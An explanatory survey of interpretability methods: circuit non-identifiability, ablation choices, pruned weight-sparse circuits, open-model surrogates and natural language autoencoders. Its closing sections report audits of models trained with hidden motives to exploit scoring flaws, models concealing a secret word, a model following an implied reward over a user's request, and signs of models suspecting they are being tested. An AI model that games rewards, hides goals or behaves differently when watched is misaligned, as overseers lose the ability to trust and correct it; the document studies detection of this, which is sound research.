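Two different circuits can pass the same intervention tests, and a circuit can pass them while doing something the full model does not do. This can happen even though a circuit is made from the model's own components, rather than being a second model that could work differently, and researchers test it by intervening inside the original model.

### How researchers test a circuit

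There are three common tests:

- **Keep.** Ablate everything outside the circuit. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient for it.
- **Remove.** Ablate the circuit and leave the rest. If the behaviour fails, the circuit is necessary.
- **Swap.** Run the model on two inputs, copy an internal value from the second run into the first, and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

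The swap test, or interchange intervention, needs a claim about what a component does. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone claims that one component holds a + b. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network answers 6. If a researcher then replaces that component's value with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 7, the answer should become (4 + 5) + 3, or 12, if the claim is right. If the component really held b + c, the answer would be 1 + (5 + 7), or 13.

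A related method, causal scrubbing, makes swaps that should not change the output if the explanation is right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes it as replacing internal values with values from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. Here researchers could use a run on 2, 1 and 9, because a + b is again 3. The answer should stay at 6, but would become 11 if the component held b + c.

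The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's steps have the same results as corresponding interventions on the network. Davies's condition for tacit knowledge was similar.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. One reason is redundancy. In the tomato network, removing either hidden unit alone would suggest that it didn't matter. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this overdetermination and warns that interventions will systematically miss such causes.

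### Two rival circuits in a network with three hidden units

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a network with one input, x, and three hidden units:

- u = ReLU(x)
- v = ReLU(x)
- w = x

The output is u − v + w, which always equals x. For inputs between 0 and 1, all three units have the value x. One person could claim that the circuit is u alone, because v and w cancel out. Another could claim that it is w alone, because u and v cancel out. The two circuits have no parts in common, but both pass all three tests. With an input of 0.2, and 0.7 as the second input for the swap, the outputs are:

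| Test | Result needed | If the circuit is u | If the circuit is w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the circuit, set the other units to 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0 + 0 = 0.2 | 0 − 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Set the circuit to 0 | Not 0.2 | 0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0 | 0.2 − 0.2 + 0 = 0 |
| Copy in the circuit's value from 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.7 |

Of the eight possible sets of units to keep, three reproduce the output: u alone, w alone, and all three units. A search that removes one unit at a time would find neither of the small circuits, because removing any single unit changes the output. The paper uses this network to prove that such searches can stop too early.

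A further intervention shows that neither small circuit is complete. If u were the entire circuit, also copying in the value of w would leave the output at 0.7. Instead, the output becomes 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.2. The keep test did not reveal this because it removed v and w together, and their contributions cancelled. A negative input also distinguishes the two circuits, because u is then 0 and only w gives the right answer. But this does not show that the network relies on w alone when the input is positive.

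In 2025 Méloux and colleagues looked for competing explanations in networks they had trained to compute simple logical functions. The networks were small enough for them to list the candidate explanations and test every one. In one strategy, they first found a circuit and then interpreted it as a sequence of logical operations. In the other, they started with an algorithm and looked for a place in the network that carries it out.

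Neither strategy led to a unique explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings: a network could have several circuits that made no errors, a circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network causally. The number of valid explanations rose sharply with the size of the network. Researchers use the term non-identifiability when the criteria do not single out one explanation.

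One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when its inputs a and b are both true, and 0 otherwise. The unit computes "a and b" if 1 stands for "true", but "not both a and b" if 1 stands for "false". Both interpretations predict the same final answer as long as each gives the value the same meaning in the next step.

### Which rivals each test removes

*Which Circuit is it?*, a 2026 LessWrong series by a writer using the name unruly abstractions, goes through the tests one by one. Its example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of two units each. Many of the network's circuits give the correct output for all four combinations of true and false inputs, and much of the series compares two of these circuits, numbered 34 and 44.

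| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Noisy inputs, and inputs far outside the training range | Does not clearly separate 34 from 44 |
| Change units inside the circuit, within their normal range | 34 follows the full network slightly more closely |
| Change units inside the circuit to extreme values | Most circuits pass |
| Change units outside the circuit, within their normal range | 34 and 44 both pass |
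| Change units outside the circuit to extreme values | Every circuit fails |
| Sufficiency and necessity | Several circuits score perfectly |
| Completeness and independence | 34 alone scores highest |
| Compare versions of 34 with different connections | All versions tie |

The first test uses only inputs and outputs. The next four come from *poking and editing the circuits*, which suggests that extreme values inside a circuit reveal little, because the units' outputs level off and different circuits then behave alike.

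The last three come from *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*. Sufficiency and necessity copy values into the circuit from another run. Completeness and independence copy values into everything else. Completeness checks that the rest of the network cannot restore the behaviour by itself, and independence checks that changing the rest does not destroy the behaviour. Only these two tests had a clear winner. That fits the example with u, v and w, where changing a unit outside u gave evidence that u was not the whole circuit.

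The ranking may not carry over to other networks, or even to the same network trained differently. When the author trained the network on noise-free inputs, one circuit did better on noisy inputs and another did better outside the training range. The remaining ties are more informative than the ranking, because they show that even with only four hidden units and a known task, none of these tests could determine which connections belonged to the circuit.

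### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Researchers often write about "the" circuit for a behaviour, as if each model had only one. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this assumption on five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words. After A B C D, some other words, and then A B C, the model should predict D.

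They varied only how common the words were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands and a control set that mixed them. For each of the five models, they drew three sets of words from each band and from the control, which gave 75 circuits. A program called ACDC found each circuit by going through the model's connections and removing those that hardly affected its output.

The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, measured as the number of shared connections divided by the number in either circuit. At that overlap, two circuits with 1,000 connections each would share about 556. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less, at 0.366. Someone who compared only the connections might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

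Further tests gave little support to that conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 points on the others, so the supposedly specialised connections helped almost as much on other bands as on their own. They also swapped internal values between runs on words from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped value at least 94% of the time, as it did when the words came from the same band.

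A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different parts of the model. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.211, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The same procedure can therefore detect a real difference, at least in a model built to have one.

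The title's claim of "one mechanism" is still somewhat strong. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer words. The researchers attribute this gap to size, because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the others' connections. That is plausible, but it means the smaller circuits left out something necessary for rare words. The method also keeps or removes each connection at every position in the text, so it could miss differences in where the model uses a connection. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which compares circuits found under different reasonable choices of method, reports that its circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

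A search may find several circuits because it is unstable, because the model contains several small circuits that each suffice, or because the model has truly separate pathways for the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues have direct evidence for the first two explanations, but not for the third. An engineer who wants to delete a behaviour needs to know which applies, because a separate pathway could take over. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to less than half a percent, which suggests that there is no complete spare pathway elsewhere but doesn't prove it. In the three-unit network, removing u reduces the output to 0 even though w could supply the answer alone, because v cancels w.

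### How the ablation method changes the score

Papers on circuits usually call the result of the keep test "faithfulness", but the test compares a cut-down model's outputs with the full model's, so it measures a kind of fidelity. The result also depends on what researchers substitute for the parts they remove. Zero ablation sets a part's output to 0, mean ablation uses its average over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its value from a different input.

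Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the effect of such choices on a well-known circuit in GPT-2. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". The score compares how strongly the circuit and the full model favour the right name:

score = 100 × (circuit's score for "Mary" − circuit's score for "John") / (the same difference in the full model)

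The circuit's discoverers had reported a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues varied the type of ablation, whether it removed whole components or single connections, and whether it applied at every position in the text. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name. The version that best matched the discoverers' own hypothesis had a median score well over 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a good average could hide many prompts on which the circuit and the model differed.

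This is partly because different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the transformer calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection, whereas resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all three found the right circuit once the search and the reference circuit were based on the same kind of ablation.

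This dependence on the ablation method is not necessarily a flaw. Explaining how GPT-2 predicts that a name should come next requires a different circuit from explaining how it chooses between two names, given that a name comes next. But readers can learn little from a circuit's score unless they know the ablation method.

The choice of ablation method can also lead researchers to prefer a worse circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to test whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also did better on held-out inputs. In one collection of automatically discovered circuits, the higher-scoring circuit did worse in 24.4% of pairs with resample ablation and in 46.2% with mean ablation, where chance would give 50%.

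Test results also depend on which connections count as part of the circuit. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the connections shared by all five conditions, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the selected connections.

### Circuits pruned from weight-sparse models

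A weight-sparse model, in which most weights are zero, should have circuits that are easier to read because each part connects to only a few others. In 2025 Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers and extracted circuits by pruning, which searches for a small set of parts that performs a narrow task well. In 2026 another researcher repeated the work on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and choosing between a question mark and a full stop.

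The replication supported Gao and colleagues' main finding. Weight-sparse models usually had smaller circuits than ordinary ones, and the circuits looked interpretable. But the researcher also found four signs that they misdescribed the models:

1. **A circuit for a nonsense task.** Pruning found about 30 parts that could answer "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version with pronouns needed about 10 parts.
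2. **A missing step.** In the original model, one attention head looked mainly at the name. In the circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the words. The circuit still worked because the parts it had kept responded strongly only to names.
3. **Changed roles.** One part distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the original model.
4. **Different behaviour on new prompts.** Circuits that did well on the prompts used for pruning often failed on others.

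The fourth result came from the task with two names, where one person is at the store and another urges "him" or "her". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the right word either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people are women, the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him". The original model was right on 81% of prompts with two people of the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule alone. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs produced a circuit that performed well enough on prompts with opposite genders. Many of those circuits gave the correct word almost no probability when both people had the same gender.

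This is strong evidence that a small, readable circuit can use a different rule from the model it came from. It is weaker evidence about Gao and colleagues' own circuits, because they used mean ablation and the replication used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher accepted that mean ablation might have been more faithful, although the circuit it produced needed about 100 parts just to match a pronoun to a name. The results also don't settle whether weight-sparse training makes models easier to understand, since pruning alone may have caused the mismatch.

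The researcher identified one way pruning can exaggerate a circuit's contribution. Before producing its output, a transformer rescales its internal values to a standard size. If pruning removes most of the parts, the rescaling amplifies whatever remains, so a few parts that only weakly favour the right answer can seem to determine the output. Fixing the scale at the original model's level produced much larger circuits, which generalised better in one model but worse in another, so the rescaling cannot be the whole problem.

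### Choosing among the circuits that pass

One response to non-identifiability is to accept several explanations at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations cannot be unique, because each depends on a chosen level of abstraction. This response works when the explanations are compatible. For example, the 75 copying circuits may all be partial descriptions of a known mechanism, in which some attention heads record which word came before each word, and others use that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. But the two pronoun rules are at the same level of abstraction and contradict each other about prompts with two women, so accepting both would mean accepting at least one false explanation.

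Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation. In the XOR network, this does not always settle the choice, because some rival circuits have the same number of connections. In the three-unit network, it means choosing u or w alone over the complete account, which needs all three units. Trained networks often contain redundant parts, so there is little reason to expect the smallest sufficient circuit to be the one they use. The pruning results show the problem more directly, because the search was for small circuits and often found the wrong rule. Simplicity makes an explanation easier to use and is a reasonable way to choose between circuits that have passed every other test, but it is poor evidence of what the model does.

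The most promising response is to judge a circuit by how well it predicts the results of interventions that nobody used to find it. A few prompts with two women are enough to expose the wrong pronoun rule. One reader of the pruning results proposed removing random or deliberately awkward subsets of the parts outside a circuit, rather than all of them at once, so that their effects cannot cancel out. In the three-unit network with an input of 0.2, this test would count against u being the whole circuit, because removing only v gives 0.4 and removing only w gives 0.

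The same reader also warned that selections that are too awkward can make a correct circuit fail because of noise. In the XOR network, extreme changes outside the circuit made every candidate fail. Researchers therefore have to say which interventions an explanation is supposed to cover. A score averaged over interventions depends on which ones they include, just as fidelity depends on the choice of inputs.

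Some circuits would remain tied after every intervention on the hidden units. For positive inputs, u and w have the same value and the same effect on the output, so changing one has the same result as changing the other. Quine's doubt about equivalent grammars seems justified here, because the network's behaviour on those inputs gives no basis for calling u the real circuit and w the spare. But an engineer loses nothing by describing both units and saying that they play the same role. The tied versions of circuit 34 could be a similar case, or they could differ in ways that only changing individual connections would reveal.

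## Using one language model to explain another

Researchers need full access to a model to test its circuits, which outsiders don't have for many of the most widely used language models. A customer of a closed model can send it text and read the reply, at best with the probabilities of a few likely next tokens. Outsiders who want to trace circuits have to study an open model, whose weights are public, and hope the findings carry over to the closed one. The open model serves as a surrogate, although nobody trained it to match the closed model.

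### Eleven models and 3,270 questions

Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested this hope in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They compared eleven models: four Llama, four Qwen, two GPT and one Gemini. They could read the internals of five and reached the other six through online services. All eleven date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for current models. They left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because the developers don't give customers any probabilities.

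Each model answered 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage. The researchers then removed one sentence at a time from the prompt, including the instructions and the question itself, and recorded how much the model's log-odds changed. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of "true" divided by the probability of "false". If a model gives "true" a probability of 90% and "false" 10%, its log-odds are ln(9), or 2.2. If removing a sentence changes the probabilities to 60% and 40%, the log-odds fall to 0.4, and the sentence's attribution is the difference, 1.8.

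The study compares models at three levels using r², the squared correlation between two lists of numbers. This value is 1 when a straight line relates the lists exactly and 0 when they have no linear relation.

- Prediction fidelity is the r² between two models' log-odds over all the questions.
- Attribution fidelity is the r² between their attributions over all the removed sentences.
- Mechanistic fidelity is the r² between measurements taken inside the two models, such as how much attention each pays to each sentence.

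Mechanistic fidelity is a weaker property than mechanistic faithfulness, because two models could give equal attention to a sentence and use it differently. Calculating it also requires access to both models, so outsiders cannot do so for a closed model. They can still check whether an open model's attention predicts a closed model's attributions.

| Measurements compared | Models | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
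| Log-odds in both models | All 55 pairs | 0.718 |
| Attributions in both models | All 55 pairs | 0.451 |
| Average attention in both models | Open models only | 0.904 |
| Average attention in one model, attributions in the other | Open models only | 0.005 |

When an open model stood in for one of the three GPT and Gemini models or the three hosted Llamas, the medians were slightly lower, at 0.669 for log-odds and 0.404 for attributions. Random variation explains little of the shortfall in attribution fidelity. Some hosted models gave slightly different results when rerun, but even for the noisiest pair, this variation would have allowed a score of about 0.91. Removing single words instead of sentences lowered the median for attributions to 0.168.

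The attention result shows that an internal resemblance can be misleading, but the r² of 0.005 makes the problem look worse than it is. Attention is never negative, whereas removing a sentence can shift the answer in either direction. When the researchers compared attention with only the size of the shift, r² rose to about 0.20, or 0.12 to 0.14 for sentences in the passage. Attention therefore carries some information about which sentences matter, though far less than the close match between models might suggest.

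### Holding the correct answer fixed

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 seems to show that models often agree on an answer but disagree about why. Much of it disappears when the correct answer is the same for every question in the comparison:

| Questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
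| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Suppose two examiners give good essays about 70 marks and bad essays about 30. Their marks will be strongly correlated even if they rank the good essays in unrelated orders, because they agree about which essays are good. Models' log-odds also form two clusters, one for each answer. An attribution is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the subtraction removes the gap between the clusters.

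The two scores are therefore not on a common scale, so the gap between them is poor evidence that models reason differently. Nor is the reversal in the last two rows good evidence that they reason alike, because keeping only questions that both models got right narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation. The attribution score is more informative by itself. When the researchers shuffled attributions among sentences with the same role and position and the same answers from both models, they got 0.175. The actual score of 0.451 is well above that, but only about half of what was achievable.

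Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs, its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94, so the open model that best matches a closed model's answers will probably also match its attributions best. An auditor would still have to measure how closely the attributions match.

### When an open model finds the right sentence

An average over all the questions also hides large differences between them. Chlenski and colleagues measured how well Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, could identify the sentence in a passage that most influenced GPT-4o. They ranked questions by how strongly Qwen's own answer depended on a single sentence. In the top third, the same sentence mattered most to both models 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. In the other two-thirds, the models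 matched 47% of the time.

An outsider can use this ranking without access to the closed model. Ranking by Qwen's confidence didn't help, because a model can be confident without relying on any one sentence. The method works mainly when Qwen answers "true", since a single sentence in the passage often states the answer. A "false" answer may rest on something missing from the passage, which removing sentences cannot reveal.

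An open model is also a poor guide to a closed model's mistakes unless it makes the same ones. When a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, they shared a top sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even in Qwen's top third. When both gave the same wrong answer, they shared one 66% to 80% of the time. This matters for auditors, who often want to explain a model's errors.

### Comparing attributions instead of outputs

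Attributions can also help test surrogates that engineers build. DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes a measure called internal fidelity in its online catalogue of evaluation methods. A tester calculates attributions for the surrogate and the target on the same inputs, for example with SHAP, and measures how much their most influential features overlap. If the target's top three features are age, income and address, and the surrogate's are age, income and occupation, they share two of the three. Another version compares counterfactuals, the changes to an input that would reverse each model's output.

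This would reveal that the explanation in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof used x₁ where the model used x₂, as long as the attribution method varied the two features separately. A measure based only on overlap would still miss errors in how a feature is used, just as SHAP missed errors in how the benefit networks used distance.

Even identical attributions would not show identical reasoning. SHAP and sentence removal use only a model's outputs on altered inputs, so two functionally equivalent models always get the same attributions. The cross-layer transcoder that skipped a step in the Boolean example would get the same attributions as its target if the tester only switched inputs between true and false. Redundancy can also hide a difference. When an input contains two clues, such as "awful" and "dreadful" in the film review, removing either one may change nothing, even if two models normally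 rely on different clues.

### Turning an internal state into text

Developers can look inside their own models, and Anthropic has trained language models to describe in English what is there. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied this method, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), to three Claude models. An NLA starts from an activation, here the list of numbers in a model's residual stream at one layer and one token.

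1. The verbalizer, a modified copy of the target model, receives the activation in place of a word and writes a short description.
2. The reconstructor, another modified copy, reads only the description and produces a new list of numbers.
3. Training adjusts both copies to bring the new list as close as possible to the original.

The score is R² calculated on activations, the share of their variation that survives this round trip:

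score = 1 − (mean squared distance from the original to the rebuilt activation) / (mean squared distance from the original to the average activation)

Guessing the average activation every time scores 0, and the three NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. This measure resembles fidelity, but it compares internal states instead of outputs.

The formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score went up. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. The fluent English therefore comes from the summaries and the penalty, not from the reconstruction score.

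Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), calls an explanation "good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". It also warns that explanations can be wrong, and that errors about a model's reasoning are harder to catch than errors about its input text.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine an explanation with two parts. The first says that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that it is "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. If someone replaced the second part with a claim that the model was estimating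 the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation, whether or not the claim was true.

In one experiment, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, replacing it would probably not have changed the answer. An NLA's score provides no such test. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first suggests how the model arrived at it.

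The logic seems right, but how much it matters depends on whether training removes false claims anyway. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations and found that deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Deleting false claims related to the text also hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that one would expect this result if the score measured closeness, since true claims tend to be closest. All the deleted claims were about the text the model was reading, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's reasoning.

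Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tried a more direct test in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. They trained one NLA in the usual way on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and began training another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. A Claude model then judged the finished NLAs' claims about new texts.

| Starting summaries | Reconstruction score | Claims judged true |
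|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Training removed useless text. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, it disappeared from the explanations within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. But a false claim about the text can still help the reconstructor if it varies with the activation. Claude's false summaries also nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes that word, scored 0.67. A few correct identifying words may therefore account for most of the score.

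The model was small and old, and the researchers used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic did for the same model. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more truthful, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details judged true. But its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, so the score is a poor guide to which NLA's claims are more likely to be true.

Other work suggests that more training will not solve this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that this rate rose in three open models as reconstruction improved, although the explanations also became more useful for prediction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes cases where reconstruction depended on the wording of a false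 claim.

### Evidence beyond the reconstruction score

Besides measuring the score, Anthropic's researchers tested whether editing an explanation could change the model's output. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's text at the end of that line suggested the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the text to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

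This might only show that adding something mouse-related makes a model write "mouse". A second experiment avoided that problem. Opus 4.6's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and when a user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and added the resulting difference to the activation, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the activation must have affected the choice through something more general. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the public version of the model.

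Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice, but not that it was a belief about rewards. It could have represented the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and the same edit might affect either. The experiment does not settle this, but it still tested an intervention designed partly from the NLA's text, and that intervention could have failed.

The NLAs have also led researchers to facts they could check elsewhere. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA's text kept mentioning Russian long before the reply began. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. In another test, an automated auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system. Anthropic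 reports that when the auditor could not search the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and under 3% with other tools. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word in most cases by describing how these models' activations differed from those of the original models.

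These results show that NLAs can reveal things other methods miss. But an auditor who fails at least 85% of the time can't conclude much from finding nothing. In the last two tests, researchers knew the answer because they had planted it, whereas an ordinary commercial model has no planted answer. Šekrst and Geld point out that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden goals and deception, which are the main reasons to use NLAs.

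Claims that a model privately suspects it is being tested illustrate the problem. NLA explanations showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The rate tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that activations representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would produce the same pattern, so the explanations could reflect the format rather than suspicion. This objection is weaker against another Anthropic test, in which researchers took the difference between activations from a prompt stating that the model was being tested and those from a matched prompt, then added it to the model. The NLA's explanations mentioned testing more often, which formatting is unlikely to explain. This shows that the NLA can detect information about being tested when researchers add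 it, but not that the same information was present on the ordinary benchmark problems.

Šekrst and Geld propose a check that does not require a planted answer. A tester edits one claim about what an activation does and sees whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it stays the same, the score gives that claim no support. If it changes, the tester adds the difference to the model and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. They also propose that developers report such claims separately from words that only identify an activation, and mark the claims as hypotheses until they pass the check.
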